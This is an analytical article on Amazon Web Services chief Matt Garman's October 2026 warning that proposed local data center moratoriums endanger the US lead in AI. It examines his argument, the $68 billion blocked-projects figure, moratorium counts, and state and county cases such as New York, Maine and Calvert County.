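# Amazon's October 2026 warning that blocked data centers threaten the US lead in AI

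## What Amazon's cloud chief argued on 2 October 2026

On 2 October 2026 Matt Garman, chief executive of Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing power and storage, published a blog post on Amazon's website about data centers, the buildings full of servers that store data and run software, including AI models. In *The race our nation can't afford to lose* (2026), Garman warned that more than 100 proposed moratoriums could lose the United States its lead in AI. A moratorium is a legal pause, usually for a fixed period, on approving or building projects such as data centers. He also offered money and more openness to host communities, the towns and counties where data centers stand or are planned.

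### Amazon's cloud business and what it spends

AWS sells cloud computing, which lets customers pay to use servers over the internet instead of buying and housing their own. Deseret News (2025), citing the data company Statista, put AWS's share of the world market at nearly 30%, ahead of Microsoft and Google. AWS was also planning to give US federal agencies more access to AI services, on systems designed for classified data. Observer's *Matt Garman, the Low-Profile Engineer Driving Amazon’s A.I. Infrastructure Push* describes one of Amazon's building projects, a $12 billion network of data center campuses planned for two Louisiana parishes, where state officials expect 540 direct jobs.

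Small data centers had been built for decades without attracting much notice, D'Innocenzio (2026) wrote in *Amazon to invest $1B into data center communities amid backlash*, an Associated Press report on the post. AI chatbots led to larger ones, because training a model and running it for millions of users takes large numbers of specialized chips, which need floor space, electricity and cooling. Some of the new buildings are much larger than football stadiums and use more energy than a small city. D'Innocenzio also cited a United Nations University projection that data centers will use 935 trillion watt-hours in 2030, nearly 3% of the world's electricity.

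Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors in late October that running AI models on AWS increases demand for its other services. Companies move their data and software to AWS, then want to run AI models where the data already is. Running the models uses more ordinary computing, storage and networking, so AWS builds more of everything. *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026), a report on the call from the Chinese financial outlet Wallstreetcn, gives this account. Jassy said Amazon was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds, or about 6,000 a day, and that customers took up the capacity almost as fast as it arrived.

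Amazon's data center spending falls under capital expenditure, which is what a company spends on long-lived assets such as buildings, servers and power equipment. Amazon's capital expenditure was $128 billion in 2025. In February 2026 the company planned to spend $200 billion for the year, in July it raised the plan to $220 billion, and on the October call Jassy kept to that number, as D'Innocenzio (2026) reported in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*. The total also covers robots, semiconductors and satellites, but most of it goes to AWS, according to 鲍. Amazon expects to spend significantly more in 2027.

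Over the twelve months to 30 September, Amazon's free cash flow (operating cash minus capital spending) was minus $42.4 billion. The spending has so far brought growth. Amazon (2026) reported that AWS sales rose 39.3% in the third quarter, the fastest rate in nearly five years, to a pace of $184 billion a year. Customers had also signed for a further $578 billion of services that AWS had yet to deliver. Amazon therefore loses money directly when a county refuses a site. Garman's argument may still be right, but his company has a large financial stake in it.

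A longer-run total, $276 billion spent on data centers from 2011 to 2025, is less certain. IT之家's *亚马逊云科技CEO加尔曼强势回应数据中心反对声浪* (2026), a Chinese technology report, credits the figure to Reuters, which got it from Amazon. It is reasonably consistent with Amazon's own earlier total of more than $184 billion spent on cloud infrastructure from 2011 to 2024. If both totals count the same kind of spending, Amazon spent about $92 billion in 2025.

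Amazon includes "both capital and operating expenditures" in its figure for data center investment in Virginia. An older state-by-state tally included maintenance and operations as well as construction, according to Fierce Network's *Here's how much AWS has spent on U.S. cloud infrastructure since 2011*. Amazon's spending figures for 2026 and for the previous fifteen years therefore probably measure different things, even though the 2026 figure is four fifths of the earlier total.

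### Public opinion when the post appeared

On 10 October, The News International's *Amazon CEO points to Netflix as data centre backlash grows* (2026) reported a recent Fox News survey in which 71% of registered voters opposed building a data center in their area to support AI. The title of a video accompanying CBS News' *Amazon vows $1 billion for data center towns* (2026) also mentioned a poll with more than 70% opposed, but that may be the same survey.

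The Fox News figure measures voters' views of an AI data center near their home. A voter could oppose one nearby and still want the United States to lead in AI, or oppose it without wanting a legal ban on all such projects. The figure is good evidence that county boards are under pressure, but much weaker evidence of what voters think about the AI race with other countries.

Garman responded to the opposition on a podcast, the *A16z Show*, arguing that no town would agree to do without Netflix. He also said Amazon should be "more upfront" about what its data centers already do for daily life. His point about public ignorance is fair, because most people use data centers all day without thinking about them. But it doesn't address the poll, since the data centers that stream films today will keep doing so even if a county rejects a new one for AI.

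### The post from beginning to end

The post is about 3,000 words long, according to the AFP report in Taipei Times' *Amazon makes vow to data center towns* (2026). Garman begins by writing that the country learned from the Second World War that it needed a domestic transportation network for defense and prosperity, and that the government began building the interstate highways in 1956. He considers what he calls "our digital infrastructure" the largest infrastructure project since the highways. He writes that shopping, banking, travel, medical care and research already depend on data centers, and that AI will add uses ranging from hospitals and schools to intelligence analysis and satellite operations.

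Garman argues that other countries also see what AI can do for their economies and security, and that the leaders will decide how the technology develops and take the largest share of its benefits. He warns that a lapse in national focus or resolve could put the United States behind, "and potentially irreparably so". He adds that myths spread fast on social media, and that there are reports of foreign countries planting misinformation about data centers. He then turns to the moratoriums, counting more than 100 under consideration. If they pass, he says, "the U.S. could be writing its own losing ticket to this race", with consequences that would last generations.

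Garman concedes that the technology and energy industries, "along with their government partners", could be doing better in some areas, and he wants the public and private sectors to treat the work as a long-term mission. He then lists what he calls "myths", beginning with the claims that data centers take all the water and that they drive up everyone's electricity rates. He ends with commitments to provide more than $1 billion for host communities over five years and to stop using nondisclosure agreements (contracts that bar a party from revealing details of a project) with government agencies.

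Garman raises the prospect of a national defeat that might be permanent before he turns to complaints about electricity bills and water. This order helps his argument because readers then weigh the complaints against that defeat. A county commissioner would more likely start with the complaints.

### How far the highway comparison holds

Garman's comparison links the data center boom to a respected project, the interstates, which disrupted many places but which most of the country came to accept. He also presents the boom as a better bargain, writing that taxpayers paid for the highways, whereas this time "private industry is picking up the tab". How alike the two projects are depends on who pays, who decides and who owns the result.

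He is largely right about payment. Amazon is spending its own money, as its negative cash flow shows. But governments have helped by collecting less tax. Texas has a sales tax exemption for data centers, which Governor Greg Abbott promised to remove in 2026 after criticism of his pursuit of the industry (Fortune, 2026). President Trump called Abbott's change of course a mistake. Amazon itself has written that Congress changed the federal tax code to encourage investment and that its own tax bill reflects those changes. A tax break is not a grant, and a defender of the industry could reply that there would be nothing to tax without the data center. That reply works only if the company would otherwise have built elsewhere or not at all.

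Electricity is a harder case because when a utility builds power lines and generating capacity for data centers and spreads the cost over all its customers, households pay through their bills rather than their taxes. The headline of a July 2026 Fortune article by Theodore J. Kury put the increase in the public's electricity prices so far at $23 billion. Garman rejects this criticism and blames an old grid that utilities failed to expand in time. Whoever is right, the claim that industry pays for everything could be false even if almost no taxpayer money goes into the buildout.

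A larger difference is who decides. Congress authorized the interstates by statute as one national system. For a data center, a company first chooses the site, and the public gets its say at the county or town board, sometimes late. Leaders of Richmond County, North Carolina, said they had signed nondisclosure agreements with Amazon before the June 2025 announcement of a data center there, according to WSOC TV's *Amazon ends data center NDAs with government agencies* (2026). Gil (2026) noted in *Amazon Is Making Concessions to Data Center Critics* that in some places such agreements kept officials from naming even the company that would use the building.

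Under this arrangement, a moratorium is one of the few ways residents can decide anything. In Calvert County, Maryland, for example, AWS withdrew its plan for a data center of about 223,000 square meters in August 2026, and two weeks later the county board paused approvals of new data centers for six months, according to IT之家. If the interstates are the model for national cooperation, the closest equivalent to the act of Congress behind them would be a national decision on where data centers should go and on what terms, which is much more specific than the shared mission Garman asks for.

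The states own the interstates and any driver may use them, whereas AWS owns its data centers and sells what they produce. Jassy expects the business to pass $1 trillion in the next five to ten years. The public gains from the services that run in the data centers, as Garman's long list is meant to show, but only as a customer.

The railroads, which Garman mentions only in passing, are a closer match. Private companies owned most of the lines and took the profits, and governments helped by granting land. The railroads also support the idea that private building can remake an economy. But the comparison is less flattering, because the public then spent decades arguing with the companies over their rates and power.

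### The argument in five premises

Garman's argument can be stated as five premises and a conclusion, without the highways. The wording is a reconstruction, since he does not number his claims.

1. The countries that lead in AI gain the most from it.
2. A country that loses its lead may never regain it.
3. The US lead depends on building data centers quickly at home.
4. The proposed moratoriums would slow that building enough to matter.
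5. The local harms of data centers are overstated, or companies can remedy them.

Therefore, communities should not enact the moratoriums.

Garman states the claims about who gains and about permanent loss almost in these words, but he mostly assumes that the lead depends on building quickly at home. He writes that the buildout is urgent "because we aren’t the only country that sees the benefits of AI". That is a reason to care about AI, but applying it to the speed of construction in Maryland or North Carolina requires three more assumptions: that computing power decides who leads, that it has to be located in the United States, and that a delay of months or a few years would change the outcome. Each of these could be true, but none follows from the fact that other countries want AI too.

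A moratorium is temporary, so it threatens the "generations" Garman writes about only if the loss of the lead is permanent. If a country can win back a lost lead, a six-month pause sets it back about six months. Garman hedges with "could" and "potentially", which makes his argument one about risk. The chance of disaster may be small, but the disaster would be so large that nobody should take the chance. Such arguments are sometimes sound, but they need at least a rough idea of how likely the disaster is, and Garman offers none.

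He says some complaints about local harms are false and answers others with promises, which make sense only if there is something to put right. These responses are consistent if they concern different harms. But a town needs to know which response applies to each of its own complaints, and a rebuttal based on national averages can't settle whether a particular well or substation can handle the demand.

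Even if all five premises are true, Garman's conclusion needs a further step, because the people he wants to persuade do not govern the country. The harm he fears arises only if many counties refuse data centers, and each county bears the noise and construction while everyone shares the benefit of national leadership. Economists call this a collective action problem, and the usual solutions are to compensate the places that bear the burden or to move the decision to a higher level of government. Garman's fund for host communities takes the first approach, which makes his post more coherent than a warning alone would have been.

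D'Innocenzio described Amazon's pledge as a reaction to a growing backlash from politicians and consumers. If community pressure helped produce the money and the end of the secrecy, a county could accept all of Garman's premises and still conclude that a short moratorium is worth having, to write rules and bargain for terms.

Much then depends on how much construction the moratoriums would hold up. In the "losing ticket" passage, Garman counts the measures but doesn't estimate the buildings, electricity or money at stake. A news headline, *Amazon warns $68 billion in blocked data centers threatens US AI lead* (Uko, 2026), attached a sum to the warning. Gil reported a much higher figure from Data Center Watch, a research project, which valued the projects that local opposition blocked or delayed in the first half of 2026 at nearly $200 billion.

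## Where the $68 billion figure comes from

The $68 billion figure comes from Data Center Watch, which the company 10a Labs runs to track local opposition to data centers. Data Center Watch found that local opposition blocked or delayed 45 US projects worth a total of $68 billion between April and June 2026, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). Garman's warning doesn't include a dollar value for the projects at stake.

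### How the number reached a headline about Amazon

Bloomberg reported the count on 21 September 2026. The technology site Tom's Hardware ran its own article the same day, *Local opposition blocked $68 billion worth of data center projects* (Uko, 2026). Two weeks later, the site published Uko's article on Garman's post, with a headline that presented the $68 billion as part of Amazon's warning. Most likely, the site reused a number it already had as background, and the headline combined it with the warning.

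The $68 billion figure and Garman's warning concern different things. The figure covers projects that local opposition had already stopped or delayed in one past quarter, with or without a moratorium. Garman was warning about moratoriums still under consideration, and a moratorium may not stop any particular project. Harpersville, Alabama, adopted a six-month pause in August although nobody had proposed a data center there, as Data Center Watch reported in *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026). Such a pause adds nothing to a total of blocked projects, even if it delays future ones.

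The figure also doesn't measure Amazon's own losses. Public accounts of the count don't break down the 45 projects by company, and AWS gave up its site in Calvert County, Maryland, in August, outside the quarter the count covers.

### What Data Center Watch publishes about its method

Data Center Watch calls its research "objective, fact-based, and nonpartisan". *Q1 2026*, the free summary of its count for January to March, gives the months covered, the totals and some political findings. It doesn't explain how the researchers find projects, value them, or decide that opposition caused a delay. The project-level data is in a longer report that Data Center Watch sells, with the price available on request. An earlier edition, *Q2 2025 Update*, cost $2,500. The report containing the $68 billion figure is also for sale, so most people who read the figure have no list of projects to check it against.

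Each of the missing rules could change the total a good deal. A wider search finds more projects, and Data Center Watch's count of opposition groups gives some reason to worry that its search widened. The count rose from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833 in the first quarter of 2026, according to Fortune (2026), and then only to 843 in the second. Opposition may really have doubled in three months and then almost stopped growing, but a wider search in the first quarter would produce the same pattern. If the researchers also searched more widely for projects, part of the jump in blocked projects since 2025 comes from the wider search.

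Data Center Watch may value each project at the investment its developer announced, which is the obvious method, but it doesn't say so in its summary. Announced sums tend to be round and to cover a whole campus, including later phases that the developer may never build. Developers also have a reason to announce large sums, because they offer counties jobs and tax revenue in return for approval. But some developers announce no sum, and a tracker has to estimate the value of those projects or leave them out. Data Center Watch seems to regard its project count as a minimum, since its summary lists "at least" 75 projects for the first quarter.

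Cause is the hardest of the three to establish. A data center can also run late because the utility can't connect it, chips are short or the developer has lost a tenant. The credit rating agency Moody's considered semiconductor shortages a more acute near-term constraint than local opposition, according to *Communities are blocking billions in data centers* (Lichtenberg, 2026). When a project faces both local opposition and a chip shortage, someone has to judge whether the opposition delayed it.

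10a Labs has a mild incentive to count generously. TechSpot calls it an AI intelligence company, while *Grassroots groups blocked 75 data center projects worth $130 billion* (Stan, 2026) calls it an AI research firm. Miquel Vila, who leads the Data Center Watch research, is a supply chain and political risk analyst, and the project's newsletter offers updates on the political risks facing data centers. Developers and investors are the natural customers for this, and they have more reason to pay when the risk looks large. The incentive is limited because customers who know the sites would notice if a listed project was going ahead without trouble.

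### Blocked, delayed, withdrawn and moved

"Blocked or delayed" covers outcomes with very different consequences for a company and for the country. Data Center Watch's own newsletters describe several that show this range, all from before the second quarter of 2026.

In Archbald, Pennsylvania, the borough voted 5–0 against a data center campus called Project Scott, which is a block in the ordinary sense. In Apex, North Carolina, the proposal for the New Hill Digital Campus was withdrawn before the town moved toward a one-year moratorium. A withdrawal is harder to classify because the developer may be avoiding certain refusal or may have changed its plans for other reasons. In Oldham County, Kentucky, officials responding to a backlash against the $6 billion Project Lincoln advanced a 150-day moratorium, which would count as a delay. In Appomattox County, Virginia, opposition to a $3 billion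 project emerged before the permit stage, so there was nothing to block yet.

If a tracker enters each project at its full value, a $6 billion project delayed by 150 days adds as much to the total as one that is canceled. The delay costs much less than that: five months of lost revenue, plus interest and whatever else the developer pays to keep the site ready. Delays are worth tracking because they can turn into cancellations, but few readers would correctly interpret a total that counts both at full value.

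Some apparent defeats don't last either. Residents of Saline, Michigan, voted against a $16 billion data center, but construction began within weeks, Lichtenberg writes. A project of that size equals 24% of the second-quarter total.

A company that fails in one county may build in another instead. Lichtenberg writes that to the large cloud companies, a blocked permit in rural Virginia is "a routing problem, not a stop sign". The first site could stay in the count of blocked projects even if the second one opens on time, so the count alone doesn't show how much computing power the country loses.

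No public account of the second quarter separates the 45 projects into blocked and delayed. Earlier cancellations allow a rough guess at the number blocked. Lichtenberg gives 25 cancellations for 2025 and more than 20 for the first quarter of 2026. Data Center Watch counted 48 and 75 blocked or delayed projects in the same periods. If those counts include all the cancelled projects, cancellations made up about half of the total in 2025 and a little over a quarter in early 2026. Applying those shares to the 45 projects gives 12 to 23 blocked projects, worth about $18 billion to $35 billion at the quarter's average value per project.

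That estimate is weak because Lichtenberg doesn't name a source for the cancellations, which may come from a different tracker, and because cancelled projects may be larger or smaller than average. Still, opponents are unlikely to have permanently blocked close to the full $68 billion.

### The quarter beside earlier ones

The totals below are Data Center Watch's, except that the half-year adds its two quarters together. The averages follow by division.

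| Period | Projects blocked or delayed | Total value | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of 2025 | 48 | $156 billion | $3.25 billion |
| January–March 2026 | 75 | $130 billion | $1.73 billion |
| April–June 2026 | 45 | $68 billion | $1.51 billion |
| January–June 2026 | 120 | $198 billion | $1.65 billion |

The $68 billion cited in a headline about a growing threat was the total for the second quarter of 2026, but that total was 48% lower than in the first quarter and 31% lower than the $98 billion that Data Center Watch had reported for the second quarter of 2025. The number of projects also fell by 40% from the first quarter of 2026 to the second.

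Opposition wasn't necessarily fading. The first quarter had been the highest since tracking began in 2023, according to Ars Technica's *$130 billion in data center projects blocked by protests* (2026), and a fall after a record is common. The half-year total was already 27% above the total for all of 2025. But Data Center Watch had described the first quarter as "a structural shift rather than a cyclical spike", and the fall in the next quarter looks more like a spike ending. It would take several more quarters to tell which description is right.

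The half-year total also assumes that no project appears in both quarters. A project that a county delayed in February and refused in May could count twice. TechSpot reports that the 45 projects made up more than half of the large projects that Data Center Watch began tracking in the second quarter. If that means all 45 were new to the list, the overlap is small and it is sound to add the two quarters together.

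The average project in the count was worth about half as much in 2026 as in 2025. Data Center Watch wrote that the first quarter roughly matched the scale of all of 2025, but the quarter had 56% more projects, worth 17% less in total. Either opponents had started to fight smaller data centers, or the researchers had started to find them. The dollar totals also depend heavily on a few giant proposals. Adding one project the size of Saline's to the second quarter would have raised the quarter's total to $84 billion, but the number of projects only from 45 to 46. The number of projects is therefore a steadier measure of the opposition over time.

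"More than half" of newly tracked projects implies that Data Center Watch added fewer than 90 large projects to its list in the quarter. Those projects may not represent the whole country, because a group that tracks opposition is likely to hear first about the data centers people are fighting. If so, the failure rate among all proposed data centers would be lower.

### Why a year's spending is the wrong yardstick

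Lichtenberg reports that in May 2026 Moody's raised its forecast of capital spending by six large companies (Alphabet, AWS, CoreWeave, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) to $785 billion in 2026 and almost $1 trillion in 2027. The $68 billion is about 9% of the 2026 forecast, and the half-year total is 25%. Lichtenberg makes a similar comparison, putting blocked projects at 8% to 20% of a single year's capital expenditure, and concludes that the companies can absorb this for now. The 20% figure matches the $156 billion for 2025 divided by the $785 billion forecast for 2026.

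The $68 billion and the $785 billion are not directly comparable, because the first is the full value of projects that developers would have paid for over several years, while the second is one year's spending, much of it on projects that began earlier. If each of the 45 projects would have taken five years to build, with spending spread evenly, and opponents stopped all of them for good, the loss would be $13.6 billion a year, or 1.7% of the Moody's forecast for 2026.

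If opponents instead stop another $68 billion of projects every quarter, the losses accumulate. After five years, twenty quarters' worth of projects are missing, each taking $13.6 billion a year out of construction, for a total of $272 billion a year. That is 35% of the 2026 forecast, although the companies' spending would presumably have grown by then. Dividing $68 billion by a single year's spending leaves out how long the opposition lasts and how many of the projects reappear elsewhere, which determine whether the loss is trivial or very large.

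The two numbers also cover different builders. Moody's forecast is for six companies that build in many countries, while the 45 projects are all in the United States and some may belong to other developers. Large cloud companies also rent many of their buildings. Lichtenberg reports that the three largest had signed leases worth $379 billion that had not yet begun. When a town rejects a building that one of them planned to rent, the canceled construction spending would have been the landlord's, and Moody's forecast for the tenant may never have included it.

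It would be fairer to compare the 45 projects with all the large US data centers that developers proposed in the same three months, preferably in megawatts, the usual measure of how much electricity a site can draw. Electrical capacity is closer to Garman's concern than dollars are, because it limits how many AI chips a site can run.

### Later counts

Data Center Watch released its first-quarter figures in June and its second-quarter figures in September. On that schedule, its third-quarter figures would come out in December.

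A separate tracker of data center cancellations, run by Relae, a climate solutions company formerly called Carbon Direct, already covers those months. Relae found that community opposition stopped 16 projects in the third quarter of 2026, up from seven a year earlier (Johnson, 2026, *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled*). *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) puts the investment halted in the quarter at an estimated $64 billion, apparently from the same data.

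If so, the average stopped project was worth $4 billion, more than two and a half times the average in Data Center Watch's second-quarter data. Opponents may have been stopping the largest projects, or the two trackers may value projects differently. Johnson's article also gives a total of $271 million for projects withdrawn or stalled since 2024. That must be a typo for $271 billion, since the third quarter alone came to far more than $271 million. The corrected total is in the same range as Data Center Watch's figures, which add up to $354 billion for the eighteen months to June 2026.

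The $64 billion and $68 billion figures are close, but Relae's quarterly figure appears to leave out projects that are only delayed, so it is much stronger evidence that local opposition was making the industry lose projects. It would have supported Garman's argument better than the number in the headline, but Relae published it in November, more than six weeks after his post.

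## What the 100 proposed moratoriums would stop

During a data center moratorium, a state or local government stops accepting or processing applications to build. Officials usually adopt one to gain time to study data centers and write rules for them. Existing data centers keep operating, and many approved projects continue. Charlotte, North Carolina, exempted existing projects from the 150-day moratorium its council passed in June 2026, according to Route Fifty's *Many localities have tried data center moratoriums, tracker finds* (2026). The measures Garman warned about would therefore mostly hold back projects not yet approved.

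### How a pause differs from a ban

Voters in Monterey Park, California, passed a permanent ban in June 2026 with 88% of the vote, and only another public vote can undo it (Adhikari, *Data Center Moratorium 2026 Tracker*, 2026). A permit refusal affects only one project. Cleveland, Ohio, refused a permit for a very large data center in its Slavic Village neighborhood two months before it adopted a general pause (WYSU, *Cleveland rejects permit for hyperscale data center in Slavic Village*, 2026). Siting rules allow data centers under certain conditions. Calvert County, Maryland, allows them only in industrial zones and sets standards for setbacks, design and noise, according to the county's website.

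A moratorium does not always restrict construction. Arizona's three-year moratorium, signed in June 2026, applies to new sales tax breaks for data centers, so a developer can still build there and pay the tax.

Garman wrote of moratoriums "being considered". Headlines by Uko and in TechRadar's *AWS says 100 proposed AI data center bans will cause damage* called them "proposed bans". But local governments mostly designed their moratoriums as pauses for writing development standards, according to *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026). The National League of Cities, which represents local governments, found that 76 of them had attempted a moratorium or ban by August, and only three had enacted permanent bans.

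A temporary moratorium can turn into a ban. Groton, Connecticut, passed a one-year moratorium on data centers larger than 5,000 square feet and later banned those larger than 12,500, according to the AI Now Institute's *Enact a Temporary Pause on New Data Center Developments (Moratoriums)*, a guide for supporters of such measures. Other moratoriums last so long that they affect developers in nearly the same way as a ban. Independence County, Arkansas, adopted one through 2031 because of its limited water supply, though nobody had proposed a data center there, Data Center Watch reported.

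Governments have a legal reason to keep their moratoriums short. Courts generally accept one that has an end date and a real planning effort behind it, Adhikari writes, and are more skeptical of one that looks indefinite. California lets cities adopt an urgent 45-day moratorium and extend it to about two years. Virginia localities have only the powers the state grants them, while Maryland counties have wider authority over their own affairs. Virginia's Frederick and Prince William counties told their staff to draft zoning changes instead of declaring a moratorium, though Front Royal and Warren County adopted one in June, according to the law firm Venable's *Data Center Moratoria Spread Across the DMV* (2026).

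Developers have sued over moratoriums with some success. Hill County, Texas, rescinded its moratorium after a developer sued for $100 million, and Olive Branch, Mississippi, overturned its own almost immediately after a lawsuit. A small county that can't afford to lose in court may give up a moratorium it could have defended.

### A tally that could lie behind "over 100"

The closest match to Garman's number comes from GatherGov, a company that monitors local government meetings and sells the information to customers including developers. Adhikari, its head of insights, published this breakdown on 10 September 2026, three weeks before Garman's post.

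| Stage reached, January to early September 2026 | Jurisdictions |
|---|---|
| Residents had asked for a moratorium, but officials had not acted | 172 |
| Officials had ordered a staff study or legal review | 232 |
| Officials had formally introduced a moratorium | 120 |
| Adopted | 270 |
| Extended | 25 |
| Rejected | 9 |
| Repealed | 5 |
| Expired | 3 |

Garman's figure of "over 100" is about right if he meant only formally introduced moratoriums, but much too low if he also meant places where officials were studying the idea. It leaves out the moratoriums already adopted, which were more than twice as numerous as those formally introduced. If all 120 of the introduced moratoriums had passed, the number adopted or extended would have risen by about two fifths, from 295 to 415. That would be a large increase, but it would hardly have changed the country from open to closed for builders.

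Garman was right to treat passage as a serious possibility. GatherGov found only nine outright rejections of moratoriums, including one by the council in Cheyenne, Wyoming, despite public support for the measure. The record probably understates how often officials initially reject moratoriums, since a county that refuses twice and then relents can be listed as "adopted."

The exact figures are less certain than the overall pattern. GatherGov used an AI model to sort the meeting records into stages, and the stages it counts as concrete action add up to 647 jurisdictions, not the 632 it reports. Counts from other trackers differ far more. The Information's *Data Center Bans Top 500 as New York, Texas Join Pushback* counted more than 500 active local bans, temporary or permanent, at the start of August, including more than 150 passed in July. The National League of Cities' list of 76 is clearly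 incomplete, because researchers at Georgia Tech found almost 40 local governments with approved moratoriums in Georgia alone.

The number may also have come from a count of measures already enacted. The law firm McGuireWoods' *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* (2026) reported in August that more than 100 local governments had bans or restrictions. If Garman's number came from a count like that, he described existing measures as proposals.

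None of these counts measures how much construction a moratorium stops. A moratorium in a town with no suitable land or power lines counts the same as one in a county where a developer is waiting to build a giant campus.

### New York, Maine, Cleveland and Texas

New York became the first state with a statewide pause on 14 July 2026, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed Executive Order 62. The order stops the state's environmental department from processing certain permits for data centers that can draw 50 megawatts or more, while another agency studies their effects on energy, water, air quality, noise and disadvantaged communities. It exempts facilities used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care. It also does not affect local permits, so a large project that needs no discretionary state permit may still go ahead, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key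 Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026). Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026) explains that applications the department had deemed complete before 14 July are also exempt.

The order ends the pause when the study is finished but sets no deadline for the study, so the pause could last longer than the one-year maximum given in news reports such as Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs data center moratorium executive order* (2026). The lack of a deadline would matter to a developer repaying a loan. The law firm Phillips Lytle (2026) pointed out that the order's text doesn't match the governor's press release on this.

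Hochul's stated reason was the speed of growth. In May 2026, data centers requesting nearly 12 gigawatts were waiting to connect to New York's grid, and more than 8 gigawatts of those requests had been added in 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026). The legislature had wanted a broader pause, and on 4 June it passed a one-year moratorium with a threshold of only 20 megawatts. The vote was 44–16 in the Senate and 102–39 in the Assembly, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium* (2026). Hochul's higher threshold exempts mid-sized data centers but still covers the large ones that matter most for AI.

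Maine nearly became the first state to enact a data center moratorium. L.D. 307 would have stopped state and local permits for data centers of 20 megawatts or more until 1 November 2027, while a 13-member council studied where to put them and how to protect electricity customers. The bill passed the House 79–62 and the Senate 21–13, according to The Maine Monitor's *Jay data center can proceed*. Governor Janet Mills vetoed it on 24 April 2026 over one project, a $550 million data center on the site of a closed paper mill in Jay.

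Mills wrote in her veto message that "a moratorium is appropriate", citing the effects of massive data centers on the environment and electricity rates in other states (Office of the Governor of Maine, 2026). She would have signed the bill if it had exempted Jay, where the developers expected more than 800 construction jobs, at least 100 permanent jobs and substantial property tax revenue. Melanie Sachs, the bill's sponsor, replied that some of the project's permits were for an earlier one, and that lawmakers had asked for proof that it would use little water and energy but received none.

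*Despite initial support, Legislature fails to override Mills' veto* (Budion, 2026) reports that the House voted 72–65 to override the veto, 20 votes short of the required two thirds, and that Mills created a similar council by executive order. In the debate, Representative Billy Bob Faulkingham made the race argument five months before Garman did, saying that the country's enemies would not stop building data centers. Mills didn't mention this argument in her veto message, and a mill town's need for jobs did more to defeat the moratorium than concern about competition with other countries.

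Cleveland's council approved a much smaller pause, lasting three months, to 16 October 2026, with the option of up to three more. It covers new standalone data centers and expansions of existing ones, whatever their size, but lets existing ones keep operating, according to the City of Cleveland's *Cleveland City Council Approves Temporary Pause on New Standalone Data Centers* (2026). The city, which had no very large standalone data centers at the time, wanted to study the effects on neighborhoods, infrastructure and water, and to hear from residents. A council member had first proposed a one-year pause, according to Axios' *Cleveland pumps the brakes on data centers* (2026). Signal Cleveland reported that the committee chairman, Brian Kazy, said the pause was neither a firm yes nor a firm no to data centers.

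Texas's statewide audit, which the state never called a moratorium, may delay more data center development than all the local moratoriums combined. On 3 August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott ordered regulators and the state's grid operator to audit every data center seeking a grid connection before any project moved forward. The Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026) lists no size threshold and no exemptions. Developers must disclose their owners, tax breaks, power and water use, and effects on neighbors. Abbott ordered the audit to protect the reliability of the grid, which had more than 474 gigawatts of connection requests. About 90% of the new requests came from data centers.

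That is more than five times the grid's record peak demand, so it probably includes many projects that nobody will build. An audit that removed them could help serious developers by shortening the queue. But E&E News' *Texas data center approval halt scrambles grid plans* reported that nobody knew how long the audit would take, which was a problem for builders. Amazon (2026) responded by promising to work with Abbott and agreeing that data centers should pay the full cost of their energy infrastructure. Garman reacted far more strongly to local moratoriums two months later.

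### Calvert County, where Amazon left before the pause

Calvert County, Maryland, had both an abandoned Amazon project and a moratorium, but the moratorium came second. Residents learned of the project in late February 2026 from an Amazon job posting. Some county commissioners had signed a nondisclosure agreement with AWS, and on 3 March the board voted unanimously to begin exploring a 24-month moratorium, according to the Southern Maryland Chronicle's *Job Postings Spark Lusby Data Center Debate* (2026).

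The board then voted against a moratorium in April, The BayNet reported, and AWS submitted its plan in early May. In June, a motion for an immediate moratorium failed on a 2–2 vote. Commissioner Mike Hart, who supported the motion, said he could not worry about AWS or lawsuits, according to The BayNet's *Calvert BOCC discusses the data center moratorium*.

Three Calvert County commissioners who had opposed a pause on data centers lost their party primaries on 23 June. Condon (2026) reported in *Amazon abandons plans for data center campus at Calvert Cliffs* that AWS withdrew on 4 August and that the county announced a hearing on a six-month moratorium the same day. The commissioners passed the moratorium unanimously on 18 August. The county stopped accepting site plans for data centers on 28 August, according to The Banner, a Maryland news outlet.

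AWS had planned a data center campus of about 500 megawatts, ten times New York's threshold, beside a nuclear plant in Maryland. *AWS Withdraws From Planned Data Center Campus Near Maryland Nuclear Plant* (Oladimeji, 2026) reports that the company attributed its withdrawal to development timelines, operational requirements and its ability to deliver quickly for customers. That may be the whole explanation, but AWS's allies on the board had just lost their seats, which would also have given it reason to worry about timelines.

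Public opposition most likely caused both the withdrawal and the pause. If so, Garman overstates how much moratoriums are to blame. Even without the power to declare a moratorium, the new commissioners could have tightened the zoning rules or imposed conditions that AWS didn't want. Persuading counties to drop their moratoriums would not have brought the Calvert project back unless voters also changed their minds.

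The pause still mattered to Natelli Holdings, another company that had proposed a data center nearby. The county wanted time to revise its zoning rules for data centers and heavy industry, and its options ranged from new rules to an outright ban, according to Fox 5 DC's *Calvert County Commissioners unanimously pass 6-month data center moratorium*. Many residents at the hearing asked for two years instead of six months. Supporters of the AWS project had expected new tax revenue, The Banner reported.

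A Maryland climate group that campaigns for moratoriums estimated in July that nearly 77% of the state's residents lived under one. The figure makes the state sound more closed to data centers than it was. Frederick County paused data center development through the end of 2026, but its leaders still planned to go ahead with a 2,500-acre campus.

### Whether a pause is good policy

Supporters mainly argue that rules take longer to write than applications take to file. If a county accepts applications while it drafts noise or water limits, developers can hurry to apply under the old rules, and a pause prevents this. Sachs presented Maine's bill as a demand for accountability, saying that developers should first have to justify a project that could reshape the grid and shift costs to other customers.

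Several places have used a pause to write rules for data centers. Social Circle, Georgia, let its moratorium lapse after passing data center regulations, and Logan County, Colorado, moved to adopt permanent rules so it could lift its own. Adhikari suggests that places with finished rules may become more predictable for builders than places that never paused. That is plausible, though the new rules could also be so strict that nobody builds.

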